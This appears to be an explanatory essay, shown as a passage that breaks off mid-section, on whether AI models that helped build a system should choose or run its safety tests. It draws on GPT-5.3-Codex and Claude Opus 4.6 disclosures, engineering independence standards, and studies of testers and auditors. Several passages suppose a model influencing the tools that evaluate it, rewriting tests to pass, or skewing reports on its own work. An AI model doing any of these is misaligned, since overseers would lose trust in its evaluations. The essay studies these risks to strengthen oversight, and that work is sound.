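# Should an AI That Helped Build a System Choose How It Is Safety Tested?

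## The question, and the separate jobs inside a safety test

AI safety testing checks, usually before release, whether an AI system can or will do something harmful, such as helping a user make a weapon, deleting files without permission or deceiving the people who supervise it. The companies that develop AI models do much of this testing themselves, and they now give part of it to AI models, including earlier versions and close relatives of the model under test. These same models also write software and help train their successors. Engineers have long argued about how separate a tester should be from a builder, and that argument now includes whether an AI model that helped build a system should have a say in how people test it for safety.

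Two companies described this situation in February 2026. One was OpenAI, which had just finished GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming and other computer work. According to *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), the team used early versions of the model to find faults in its own training, manage its deployment, and diagnose its test results and evaluations. OpenAI presented this as a gain in speed and gave no warning about it.

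Anthropic published its model Claude Opus 4.6 with a *System Card* (2026), a long report on the model's abilities and safety tests. Under time pressure, Anthropic staff had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that evaluated it, analyse the results and fix problems. The *System Card* warns that a misaligned model, one with aims its developers did not intend, could influence the tools used to measure it. It adds that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

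Anthropic judged the risk small for Opus 4.6 because it thought its standard training was unlikely to produce a model with coherent, dangerous goals, and because it had found no evidence of such goals in this one. The second reason is weaker than it seems, since some of the search for evidence may have run on software that the model had helped to repair. It still counts for something because outside testers such as the UK AI Security Institute also examined the model. But both reasons concern a model that wants to cheat. A model with no bad aims can still misunderstand a requirement and "fix" a test to match the misunderstanding. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whose reaction Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Claude Opus 4.6*, saw the disclosure as a reason to want independent evaluators with real authority.

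AI has quickly taken on more of the building since then. Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from about 1% early in the year, Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026). AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work and did none of it with full autonomy. In October, LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reported that Claude writes 90% of its own code, a figure taken from Anthropic's stock-market filing.

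Anthropic's method for calculating the 26% is a small example of the problem. On the scale it used, AI "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reported that the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then studied how staff and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model graded the degree of automation. If Claude tends to overrate or underrate Claude's contribution, the 26% is correspondingly too high or too low.

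### What a test consists of

Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, the written statement of what it should do. Validation means checking that the system does what its users and the public need. Coding agents, for example, are AI systems that edit files and run commands by themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a known fault in them: an agent that comes across a user's own edits is more likely to attempt something destructive, such as undoing them. If the specification requires the agent to leave those edits alone, verification establishes whether it does. But if nobody thought to forbid posting the user's passwords on a public page, an agent could do that and still pass verification, and only validation would catch the omission.

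A test runs the system once under chosen conditions and compares what happened with what should have happened. The system being tested, called the target, may be an ordinary program or an AI model. A testing agent is an AI that chooses, writes, runs or scores tests of the target.

The comparison needs a test oracle, which is whatever determines the right result. It may be an expected output, a scoring rule, an expert's opinion or another model's judgement. For the coding agent, a sensible oracle is the rule that every line the user changed must still be there at the end. A careless one might require only that the program still runs, so the agent could delete the user's edits and pass. Such a test achieves fault triggering (it makes the faulty behaviour occur) without fault detection (correctly reporting the behaviour as a failure). A tester needs both a scenario that triggers the fault and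 an oracle that counts it as a failure, and someone who is good at designing one may not be good at designing the other.

### Who does what

People often speak of "running a safety evaluation" as if it were one task. It contains at least seven jobs, and different people or machines can hold them:

1. **Naming the hazards:** deciding which harms matter enough to look for, such as lost files or help with weapons.
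2. **Choosing the scenarios:** turning a hazard into particular situations, for instance a user who edits a file while the agent is working on it.
3. **Building the test software:** writing the code that sets up the scenario, passes it to the target and records what the target does.
4. **Running the tests:** starting the runs, watching them and repeating those that crash.
5. **Scoring:** applying the oracle to each run.
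6. **Interpreting:** working out whether a bad score reflects a dangerous model, a broken test or something else.
7. **Reporting:** deciding what reaches the people who approve the release, and the public.

In one small study from the GPT-5.3-Codex launch, the AI did most of these jobs and a person did one, choosing the question. An OpenAI researcher wanted to know how much more work the model was getting done per turn of conversation. GPT-5.3-Codex devised the measures, a set of simple text-matching rules that counted clarifying questions, pleased and displeased replies, and signs of progress. It ran them over all the session logs and wrote a report concluding that people were happier and the agent was making more progress. That may well be true, but the model had chosen the oracle for a measurement of its own performance, and the researcher would have had to read the matching rules to know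 whether they measured happiness. Because this was a product study, a mistake would do little harm.

OpenAI divided the work differently for one of its biology tests. Scientists with doctorates wrote down 52 laboratory procedures they had used themselves, added realistic errors, and wrote three questions about each, for a total of 156. Other experts reviewed the material, and twelve more answered the questions to provide a baseline for the model's score. An AI could run all 156 questions and diagnose a crashed run without changing the scenarios or answers. OpenAI did not say which evaluations the early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex had helped diagnose, so outsiders can't tell how close the model came to working on tests like this one.

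Jobs that look clerical can change the result, however. OpenAI had technical trouble setting up CVE-Bench, a collection of web-security challenges, so it ran only 34 of the 40. Scoring rules also matter. On another of the biology tests, an older model, GPT-5.2-Thinking, declined to answer or gave a deliberately limited answer 30% of the time, which made it look less knowledgeable than it was. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, it therefore counts such answers as successes, so that holding back doesn't hide what the model can do. If it counted them as failures, the same transcripts would make the model look safer. Anthropic's card reports that the company improved its software for spotting cheating on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. Anthropic then marked three more answers wrong, which lowered the model's best single-agent score from 83.97%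 to 83.73%. The change is tiny, but an AI that debugs evaluation software works on this kind of code.

People controlled the final stages of the process. Three Anthropic teams wrote up the dangerous-capability results for Opus 4.6, another in-house team criticised the report, and two executives made the decision. The automated tests no longer showed clearly whether the model could replace a junior researcher, so Anthropic relied on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought it could. Opus 4.6 therefore helped with the software and analysis in the middle of its own evaluation, but influenced the final decision only through that earlier work.

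### Three ways of being close to the target

How close an AI is to the system it tests matters as much as which jobs it holds. It can be close in three ways, and it may be close in one way but not another.

Shared context means that the testing agent has seen the builder's code, conversation, plans or earlier verdicts. People can grant or withhold it from one session to the next by controlling what the agent reads. An agent that opens a project for the first time and reads the builder's notes shares context, even if it wrote none of the code.

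Shared authorship means that the testing agent produced all or part of what it is testing. A developer can run thousands of copies of one model at once, all with the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. A fresh copy has no record of the code that another copy wrote, but it would probably have written something similar, so it still counts as an author. Authorship can also be partial. Early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, helped debug the training run that produced the finished model.

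A model family is a set of models from one developer that share a base model, training data or training methods. Members of a family may share blind spots even when they have never seen each other's work, and clearing the conversation would not remove them. Opus 4.6 working on its own evaluation software is the most extreme case, because the tester and the target were the same model.

Depending on the kind of closeness, the remedy may be to withhold the files, give the work to an agent that didn't help build the system, or use a model from another developer. None of these addresses who employs and pays the tester, which engineering standards also treat as part of independence.

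### Five arrangements

Five ways of pairing a builder with a tester cover most of the practical choices.

| Arrangement | Shared context | Shared authorship | Shared model family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The builder writes the tests in the same conversation | Yes, all of it | Yes | Yes, same model |
| 2. A fresh copy of the same model sees only the specification | No | Through another copy | Yes, same model |
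| 3. An earlier model of the family tests its successor | Varies | Often in part | Yes |
| 4. A model from another family sees all the project files | Yes | No | No |
| 5. An outside body picks the hazards and uses AI only to run the tests | Depends on what the developer hands over | Depends on the AI it uses | Depends on the AI it uses |

Having the builder test its own work in the same conversation takes the least effort and is an ordinary part of programming with AI. 吕 (2026), in *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品*, repeats an example from Anthropic. A data-processing job fails overnight, and an engineer hands Claude the failure report and tells it to fix the problem. Claude reads the logs, finds the cause, writes the repair, tests it, reruns the job, compares the results and writes the explanation. Nobody would want to forbid this. Anthropic encouraged something similar on SWE-bench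 Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. Opus 4.6 scored 81.4% when told to write its own tests before attempting each problem, against 80.8% without the extra instructions. Those instructions also called for more tool use and more thorough reasoning, so the 0.6-point difference can't be attributed to the tests alone.

A fresh copy that sees only the specification cannot simply repeat the builder's reasoning, but it can still interpret an ambiguous sentence the same way. If the specification says "keep the user's changes" and the builder took "changes" to mean edited lines, the fresh copy may do the same, and then neither will think of a file that the user deleted on purpose.

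Developers already use earlier models in testing. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 as a grader and transcript reviewer when it assessed the model's successor, Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Claude Opus 4.6*, an online reference page about the model. An older model is appealing for this role because developers have had time to get to know it. But it comes from the same company and probably from similar training, and it may have written some of its successor's code.

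A model from another family with all the project files is the opposite of the fresh copy. It was trained differently and has no work of its own to defend, but it reads everything the builder wrote, including comments on which parts are safe and which tests have passed. That material can help it find a weak point quickly, or it can make the model conclude that there is nothing to look for.

Having an outside body pick the hazards changes who does each job more than how closely the testing AI is related to the system. People with no stake in the product decide what to look for, and the AI runs the tests, whichever model family it belongs to. The difficulty is then giving outsiders access. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that the company plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable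 to that of its own risk-assessment teams.

Even when a developer gives outside evaluators good access, it can still control part of what they publish. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, had a high level of access to Anthropic when it studied how far AI was speeding up the company's research. *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Scripps News, 2026) reported METR's headline finding that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice about redactions. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had removed material, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could speed up other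 AI developers. METR interpreted the evidence itself, but readers had to take much of that interpretation on trust.

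## What engineering standards mean by independence

Engineers who write software for aircraft, reactors and spacecraft decided decades ago that the people who check a critical system should be somewhat independent of the people who build it. They call this independent verification and validation (IV&V). Standard 1012 from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE, 2005) defines IV&V as verification and validation performed by an organisation that is technically, managerially and financially independent of the developers.

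That wording comes from the 2004 edition. In *Verification, Validation, Reviews, and Audits for Digital Computer Software*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission endorsed that edition, with exceptions, for safety systems in nuclear power plants. IEEE (2025) has since published a 2024 edition, which covers hardware and whole systems as well as software. IEEE now lists artificial intelligence and machine learning among the standard's keywords, alongside independent V&V and integrity levels, which rate how much is at stake if something fails.

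### Three kinds of independence

For technical independence, IEEE asks for checkers who took no part in the development and who work out for themselves what the problem is and how the system solves it. People close to a solution tend to overlook subtle errors in it.

The checkers should also have their own test and analysis tools. Both sides may share a tool if a second version would cost too much, as with a system simulator, but the checkers first test it because a fault in it could hide faults in the software. IEEE exempts off-the-shelf tools with a long history of use. Under the testing rule, the evaluation software that Claude Opus 4.6 helped to debug would need a separate check before anyone relied on the scores it gave Opus 4.6.

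Managerial independence means that the checkers belong to a separate organisation from the developers and the programme's managers. They set the schedule and choose which parts of the system to test, which techniques to use and which problems to pursue. They send their findings to the developers and the programme's managers at the same time, without needing the developers' approval.

Managerial independence therefore includes choosing what to test. A tester with a fresh mind and excellent tools still isn't independent in IEEE's sense if the builder decides what to examine. Of the seven jobs in a safety test, naming the hazards, choosing the scenarios and reporting the results depend most on managerial independence.

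Financial independence means that someone outside the development organisation controls the checkers' budget. Otherwise the developers could divert the money before the checkers finish, or influence them by threatening to do so. *Verification and Validation Without Independence* (Arthur and Nance, 2000) repeats a question from Lewis, an earlier writer on the subject, about whether a meat inspector should work for the packing house.

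AI developers have most of these powers over the people who evaluate their models. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how the companies largely control what gets assessed, who tests, who pays and what the public sees. Illinois enacted a law in July 2026 that will require large AI developers to undergo yearly audits from 2028 by auditors who are financially independent of them. Financial independence alone would not stop a developer from deciding what its auditor looks at.

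IEEE's detailed account of the three kinds of independence is guidance, in an annex labeled "informative". In the 1998 edition, which Arthur and Nance reproduce, the checkers "must" formulate their own understanding of the problem, but IEEE softened this to "should" in the 2004 edition. The obligation to use fully independent checkers usually comes from a regulator or from other standards imposed on the project.

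### Weaker forms, and when they are enough

IEEE describes five common ways of organising the work and rates how much of each kind of independence they preserve.

| Form | Who checks | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | A separate team that reports to the company managing the whole project | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
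| Integrated | A separate organisation that works side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Internal | The developer's own staff, preferably people who didn't build the system | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's own staff, working alongside the builders and checking that they follow procedure | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

The integrated form gives up some of the fresh viewpoint for speed. Its checkers read unfinished work and attend the developers' reviews, so the developers hear about problems quickly, but someone else manages and pays the checkers. Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators, and OpenAI has promised to do the same, according to Kalkar and colleagues. These evaluators fit IEEE's integrated form if an outside organisation controls their work and budget. If the AI companies control both, the evaluators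 are closer to the internal or embedded form.

IEEE also accepts internal checking when nobody has specified a degree of independence and the staff's familiarity with the system is worth more than an outsider's objectivity.

The amount of checking software needs depends on its integrity level. In IEEE's example scheme, level 4 is for software whose failure could cause death or another grave loss that nothing could mitigate. Level 3 covers serious harm, such as permanent injury, that people could at least partly mitigate. Level 2 covers minor consequences, and level 1 covers negligible ones. An alternative scheme also considers likelihood, but an error with catastrophic consequences is still level 3 when the conditions for it arise infrequently.

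The level affects how much checking is done and who does it. At level 4, the checkers might formally document how each module could fail, while at level 3 they might consider only significant failures and record them informally during a design review. Regulations generally require classical IV&V at level 4, and IEEE considers the modified form appropriate at level 3. A whole system takes the level of its most critical part.

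IEEE also gives any tool that inserts or translates code, such as an automatic code generator, the same integrity level as the software it affects. IEEE wrote this rule long before language models could program, but a coding model does much the same job as a code generator. If a model writes part of a reactor's shutdown software, it should probably be treated as level 4 too, even if it is described as a productivity tool.

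Standards have grades of independence mainly because of cost. Arthur and Nance cite Lewis's estimate that independent verification and validation (IV&V) throughout a project adds roughly 10 to 18% to development costs. Florence (2012), in *Independent Verification and Validation (IV&V)*, warned that for complex, critical systems it can cost as much as the development itself. Whether the extra faults found justify the cost is a separate empirical question.

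### Aircraft, industrial plant and cars

Three other safety standards are more specific about which tasks need a separate person, department or organisation. DO-178C covers aircraft software. Sion and April (2026) note in *Who Verifies the Builder?* that it requires more checking, and more independent checking, as the software's level rises towards A, the most critical. IEC 61508 covers industrial safety systems and uses safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4, with 4 the most demanding. ISO 26262 covers road vehicles and uses automotive levels (ASIL) from A to D, but here D is the most demanding, the reverse of the aircraft order.

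| Standard | Task | Lower levels | Higher levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Checking source code against the detailed requirements | Level C: the programmer may do it | Levels A and B: a different person |
| IEC 61508 | Judging whether the system achieves the safety it needs | SIL 1: a different person; SIL 2: a different person or department | SIL 3: a different department or organisation; SIL 4: a different organisation |
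| ISO 26262 | Judging whether the vehicle system achieves the safety it needs | ASIL A: no requirement; ASIL B: recommended, by a different person | ASIL C: someone outside the team; ASIL D: someone outside the department's management, resources and release authority |
| ISO 26262 | Reviewing the analysis of hazards | Someone outside the department, as at ASIL D | The same |

At the middle levels, IEC 61508 bases the assessor's required independence on how new and complex the design is and how much experience the developers have with similar designs. A novel system needs a more independent assessor. Frontier AI models would count as both novel and complex, however experienced their developers are.

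The last row of the table matters most for the choice of tests. ISO 26262 requires its strictest level of independence for the review of the hazard analysis, even when the system turns out to be low-risk. This makes sense because the hazard analysis determines the risk level, which determines how much checking everything else gets. An engineer who underrates a hazard at the start therefore makes it less likely that anyone will notice the mistake later. The same applies to an AI that helps decide which of its successor's possible harms to test for.

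DO-178C's independence requirement separates individual people, including in test writing. The person who writes test cases from the detailed requirements should not be the person who wrote the corresponding code. A tool can take the place of the second person if the developer can show that it is fit for the job. That would be the difficult part for a language model, because its output varies from run to run.

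### NASA and the Space Shuttle

NASA has its own IV&V programme. The agency's software engineering rules, NPR 7150.2, require IV&V only for projects in the top category, second-category projects whose payloads can tolerate the least risk, and any others that the head of a mission directorate selects.

Within a project, analysts concentrate on the parts where failure would matter most. Under NASA's *IVV 09-1* (2023), the programme's technical procedure, they assess risk, identify the critical parts of the system and record their chosen tasks in a project plan. They revise the plan if a design change creates a new hazard.

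They ask throughout whether the software will do what it is supposed to do, avoid doing what it is not supposed to do, and respond as expected under adverse conditions. For a coding agent, the first question might be whether it completes a repair, the second whether it leaves the user's other files alone, and the third what it does when a command fails halfway through. A builder's tests can easily favour the first question, because that is what the builder has been working on.

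NASA's analysts develop and document their own understanding of the system, its goals and its operating environment, and they use it as their reference. Independence in this programme still allows a lot of communication with the developers, with whom the analysts exchange technical information and coordinate their plan.

*Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a chapter in a National Research Council committee's 1993 study of Space Shuttle software, similarly defines independence as a team's freedom to work without interference or restraint. The committee thought a fresh viewpoint was critical for finding subtle errors in requirements, design and code that developers' own tests miss. A team that controls its own agenda and budget can act on what it finds.

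The committee also thought the work's greatest value came from constant feedback between checkers and developers. The US Air Force told the committee that a capable IV&V team gave developers a reason to be more careful. However, the further that team was from the daily work, the longer its findings took to reach the people who could use them, which is a drawback of full separation even when money is plentiful.

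The Shuttle programme had several partly independent groups. IBM, a development contractor, had a checking team that reported to a different part of the company than its developers did. Two outside firms, Intermetrics and Smith Advanced Technology, also checked the software, but they reported to NASA at the same level as the development contractors. Intermetrics concentrated on ascent and descent, and looked at other parts only after the programme had identified them as pressing issues. A safety office at the Johnson Space Center reported to the centre's director, outside the Shuttle programme, but got some of its money from the programme.

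The committee classed the outside firms' work as the modified form, but judged that form more strictly than IEEE later did. The committee described the checkers as taking direction and money from the same organisation as the developers. IEEE rates the form's financial independence as rigorous because the checkers have a separate budget, but that budget protects them less if the person who sets it is also responsible for meeting the delivery date.

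### What independence could mean for an AI tester

An AI model has no salary, career or line manager, so these definitions have to be adapted somewhat. In Sion and April's version, a technically independent verifier doesn't share the builder's conversation, reasoning or files, and may also be a different model.

People can inspect the testing agent's "own understanding" if the agent reads the specification and writes its tests before it sees the program, and nobody may alter those tests afterwards. Sion and April tried this with three small software services that Claude Sonnet 5.5 had built. They used 46 seeded faults, which are defects planted on purpose, to compare Sonnet's own tests with those of verifiers working in fresh conversations.

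Sonnet's own tests detected 85.1% of the faults on average. A fresh copy that saw only the specification detected 90.6%, and one that wrote tests from the specification and then added more after reading the program detected 95.4%. All the programs Sonnet built were correct, so the experiment couldn't show whether a fresh copy would catch the builder's misunderstandings. It did show that the copy tested things the builder had implemented correctly but hadn't tested.

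The order of reading also mattered. Sion and April had deliberately left five points open in one specification. The copies that started from the specification alone noticed two of those points in most runs. A copy that read the program and the specification together never noticed either, presumably because the program already supplied an answer. This is good evidence, though from a single small service, that a model can lose a fresh viewpoint much as IEEE fears people do.

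IEEE's requirement for staff who took no part in development is hard to apply to an AI, since a fresh copy of the builder still counts as an author. IEEE's advice on comparing a program with a separately built prototype rests on the assumption that two independent sources will seldom make similar errors. But Sion and April point out that separately developed programs failed in correlated ways in a well-known experiment by Knight and Leveson. Human evaluators can have this problem too. Kalkar and colleagues report concern that many of them share social circles and schools of thought with the AI companies' staff.

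For managerial independence, Sion and April require that the builder's automated process not start, configure or stop the verifier. The verifier's freedom therefore depends on whoever controls the model. A developer can tell a testing agent to examine whatever it considers important, and the agent may choose well, but the developer can also rewrite that instruction, withhold a file, or discard an unfavorable run and start again. A human inspector in that position could complain or resign, while a model's objection may appear only in a transcript that the developer controls.

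Letting an AI that helped build a system choose the tests freely therefore doesn't make it managerially independent, because it still isn't separate from the builder. To satisfy the IEEE standard, someone outside the development organisation would have to control the selection, though that person could still ask the builder for suggestions. The reporting requirement is easier to apply to an AI, because the full record of every run can go automatically to the developers and to the people who approve the release.

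Sion and April replace financial independence with "incentive independence", meaning that the verifier's objective must not depend on the builder's success. Some incentives appear in the instructions, such as an order to get the product ready to ship by Friday. Others come from earlier training, which may have rewarded the model for making tests pass. Moving a human team's budget to another department protects the team from pressure, but no comparable step removes a tendency a model acquired in training.

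The original financial question still matters because models cost money to run. In Sion and April's study, testing from the specification alone took about 67,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) for each run on a service. Adding tests after reading the program raised that to about 126,000. A developer who controls the computing budget could cut the second stage and detect fewer problems. If an outside evaluator rents its testing model from the company under test, that company could also restrict the evaluator's access.

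The fresh copy in arrangement 2, which sees only the specification, has partial technical independence, but it would probably rate no higher than IEEE's "conditional". It also has little information for anything beyond verification. NASA's analysts study a system's goals and surroundings, which the copy can't do from the specification alone. If the specification omits a hazard, such as an agent posting a user's passwords, the copy must think of it unaided. If the builder wrote the specification, the copy starts from the builder's account of the problem.

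The model in arrangement 4, which comes from another family, has all the project files and can therefore examine far more, including whether the specification makes sense. But the 1993 committee wanted checkers to form their understanding without influence from the development team, and this model reads the builder's explanations and earlier verdicts. This arrangement resembles the integrated form, in which technical independence is conditional. Having the model write some tests from the specification before it opens the other files would help.

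Sion and April's closest comparison used GPT-5.5 as the verifier. It wrote tests from the specification, then read the program, and detected 85.1% of the seeded faults. The builder's own tests detected the same share, and a fresh copy of Sonnet that followed the same steps as GPT-5.5 detected about ten percentage points more. It should not be assumed, then, that a different company's model will find more faults. The result is weaker evidence about arrangement 4 itself, because GPT-5.5 never saw the builder's notes or tests, and with only one pair of models, a difference in ability could explain the result.

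Neither arrangement determines whether the testing is managerially or financially independent. If the development team launches the tester, decides what it reads and pays for its computing time, the testing is internal at best, whichever company trained the model. An outside organisation could use the same model with the same files and have full managerial and financial independence, as long as it chose the tests and controlled its own budget.

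## Do independent human testers and auditors find more?

Engineering standards call for independent checkers on the assumption that builders overlook faults in their own work. Many programmers know this idea from computer scientist Glenford Myers's textbook *The Art of Software Testing* (1979), which advised programmers to avoid testing their own programs.

One of Myers's two reasons was that a programmer who has misunderstood the problem will probably carry the misunderstanding into the tests. Suppose a customer asks for software that sends a bill "every month", meaning on the same date each month, and the programmer thinks it means every 30 days. The programmer will write a test that moves the clock forward 30 days and checks for a bill. The test will pass even though the software sends bills on the wrong dates.

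Myers also thought that programmers don't really want to find faults in their own work. Someone who has spent weeks getting a program to run must then try to break it, and may worry about how a manager will judge the results. He thought programmers could test their own programs, but less effectively than other people could, and that the original programmer was the best person to repair a fault once somebody had found it.

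The misunderstanding and the reluctance need different remedies, because one is a problem of knowledge and the other of motive. A colleague who has never seen the billing program might read "every month" correctly, even if the same manager pays them both. A bonus for every fault found would make the programmer look harder but wouldn't correct the misreading.

### The habit of checking that things work

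In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. Many guessed that the numbers went up by two and proposed sets such as 8, 10, 12. These sets always fit, because the real rule was only that the numbers increased. They would have discovered their mistake by trying a set that broke their guessed rule, such as 1, 2, 3.

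Software testers behave in much the same way. Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues (1994), in *Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective*, ran two experiments in which people with different levels of expertise tested software. The testers tended to test only what the specification said the program should do. Greater expertise and fuller specifications partly reduced this habit.

Psychologists call this positive test bias. On a form that asks for a date, entering 14 March is a positive test, while entering 30 February challenges the program. *Positive test bias in software testing among professionals* (Leventhal, Teasley and colleagues, 2005) reviews the group's research and reports about four positive tests for every one that challenged the program. Skilled computer scientists who received no specification made one up to test against and still favoured positive tests.

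In *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing*, Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman (1994) found the bias in every condition they tried. In some cases it was stronger when the program contained faults. They also had testers talk aloud as they worked, and concluded that the specification largely determined which ideas the testers set out to check.

A positive test can still find a fault, since programs often fail in ordinary use. The four-to-one ratio therefore describes how people test, not how many faults they miss. The experiments are also about thirty years old. They examined the effects of expertise, the completeness of the specification and the presence of faults in the program, but they didn't compare a program's author with someone who hadn't written it.

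They suggest that separating the tester from the builder isn't enough. A newcomer who receives the builder's specification will probably spend most of their time checking the items it lists.

### NASA's trial of an independent team

Around 1980, NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center tried independent checking on software that supports satellites from the ground. Its Software Engineering Laboratory, run with the University of Maryland and a contractor, Computer Sciences Corporation, kept detailed records of faults and working hours. Page's *Methodology Evaluation* compared two projects that had an independent team to two similar projects from about a year earlier that didn't.

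The independent team checked the requirements and design, ran its own system tests and reported everything it found, but fixed nothing. It was small and added 16 to 18% to the development effort. Its members worked for the same contractor as the developers but in a different part of the company, so IEEE would probably class the arrangement as internal.

The share of recorded faults that came from ambiguous or misread requirements was 84 to 90% lower than in the earlier projects. The laboratory only began formal records when coding started, so the drop suggests that the team had cleared up most of these problems during design. If Myers was right about misunderstandings, an outsider should catch this kind of fault.

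The other results were disappointing. Acceptance testing, in the table below, is the last round of tests before the users take over the software.

| Measure | Two earlier projects | Two projects with an independent team |
|---|---|---|
| Share of design faults that involved several parts of the program | 23% and 18% | 26% and 23% |
| Share of all faults found after acceptance testing began | 18.2% and 23.0% | 15.6% and 17.5% |
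| Share of all faults found once the software was in use | 3.4% and 5.3% | 5.0% and 6.9% |
| Cost of fixing a fault found after acceptance testing began, compared with the average fault | 2.8 times in both | 2.9 and 2.8 times |

Once in use, both independently checked programs had more faults per thousand lines than the laboratory's average of 0.5 to 0.6. Together they cost about 85% more per line than the earlier pair. Page concluded that the method was very expensive, hadn't improved the process and had been a "management headache". The laboratory's published account, *A practical experience with independent verification and validation*, also reported no benefit to the process or the product.

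The 85% figure overstates the usual extra effort, because the two earlier projects had taken less effort than average. The laboratory's projects normally took about 1.7 staff-months per thousand lines. On the independently checked projects, the developers alone took 2.2, and with the checkers' hours included the total was roughly 50% above normal. That is still far more than the 10 to 18% Lewis estimated for independent checking.

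Much of the excess came from the developers' side. Page had expected dealing with the checkers to take about 10% of the developers' effort, but their costs rose by three times as much, partly because of other problems on the projects. The developers already had strained relations with the people who wrote the requirements, ran the acceptance tests and scheduled the computers. The independent team became one more adversary, and the manager in charge of both teams had twice as many complaints to settle.

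Four projects are too few to settle the question. Independent teams weren't assigned at random, so differences in staff or software could explain much of the gap. Page also admitted to many first-time mistakes, and expected the method to pay for itself on larger projects, or on smaller ones that needed to be especially reliable, such as onboard spacecraft software.

The finding that the checkers did not improve quality is harder to dismiss. They worked in addition to everything the developers normally did, so the comparison should have favoured the projects with checkers.

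NASA's *SWE-066* still recommends, as best practice, that an organisation outside the development team plan, conduct, witness and approve the formal tests of software in the agency's top three classes.

### Taking the system tests away from developers

Until 1992, developers at the same laboratory tested each complete system, and then a second group, representing the users, ran a very similar set of tests. That year, the laboratory abolished the developers' round and gave the job to an independent group with experience of satellite operations. The developers still tested whether newly written parts worked together before handing them over.

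Waligora and Coon, in *Improving the Software Testing Process in NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory*, compared nine projects that used the new method with six from the few years before. The cost of testing each new line of code fell by 40%. Developers spent 78% less effort on testing, while the independent group spent 33% more than the users' representatives had before.

The number of faults recorded during development also fell, from 2.8 to 1.5 per thousand lines of code. Waligora and Coon acknowledged that they couldn't tell whether the software was better or the testers were missing more. Most of the new systems had only just gone into use, so there was little information on how often they failed in practice.

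Other things changed besides independence. The new group began work about halfway through development and tested each version while the developers wrote the next. Cutting out duplicate tests would probably have saved money whoever ran the remaining ones. Waligora and Coon also cite a more closely matched comparison of three methods by Sova. It found that the independent method was the most efficient and left the fewest faults, but it covered only two projects per method.

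*Adding Value to the Software Development Process* (1998) describes a study for NASA's Langley Research Center that was more favourable to independent checking. Two groups developed software from the same requirements, but only one had independent checkers. The group with checkers found faults earlier, took much less time to remove them and produced a substantially more robust program.

Arthur and Nance, apparently describing the same study, report that the group with independent checkers found faults a full phase of development earlier and needed half the effort to remove them. They also mention that both groups did some verification and validation, which makes the study a fairer test of independence than a comparison with no checking. But the study compared only two groups, so the result may have depended on who was in them, and the independent checkers may also have added extra effort.

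Estimates of the cost differ just as widely. Arthur and Nance cite a 1981 study by Radatz, who estimated that finding faults sooner recovers 20 to 28% of the checkers' cost if they start at the coding stage, and 92 to 180% if they start with the requirements. At the upper end of that second range, independent checking would save more than it costs. Page's team also checked requirements and caught the misreadings that are supposed to be expensive later, but the expected savings did not appear.

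None of these studies compared how many faults a program's author and a stranger found in the same program, which would be the most direct test of Myers's rule. The US Air Force told the Space Shuttle software committee, whose report the National Academies published, that independent teams had found faults that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, but this is testimony from an experienced customer, without a comparison group. Overall, the case for outside checkers looks strongest for catching misread requirements. It is much less certain whether they make the finished software more reliable.

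### Auditors who no longer worked for the factories

The strongest evidence on motive comes from pollution control. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who measured the plant's emissions and sent a report to the state regulator.

The rules barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and allowed the regulator to disqualify auditors who filed false reports. But plants, auditors and the regulator all agreed privately that the reports were unreliable. A plant could buy one for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, much less than it cost to take the required samples and have a laboratory analyse them.

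Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year trial. It covered 473 plants in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities. About half, chosen at random, stayed under the old system, and the researchers changed four things for the others:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
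- They paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average.
- They sent engineers from technical colleges to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they paid more to the auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' readings.

Near the end of the trial, the engineers also measured emissions at some plants under the old system and found that the ordinary audits were misleading. Auditors reported that 73% of plants emitted particulates (fine solid matter such as soot) at 75 to 100% of the legal limit, but the engineers found only 19% in that range. The auditors reported 7% of plants as over the limit, while the engineers found 59%.

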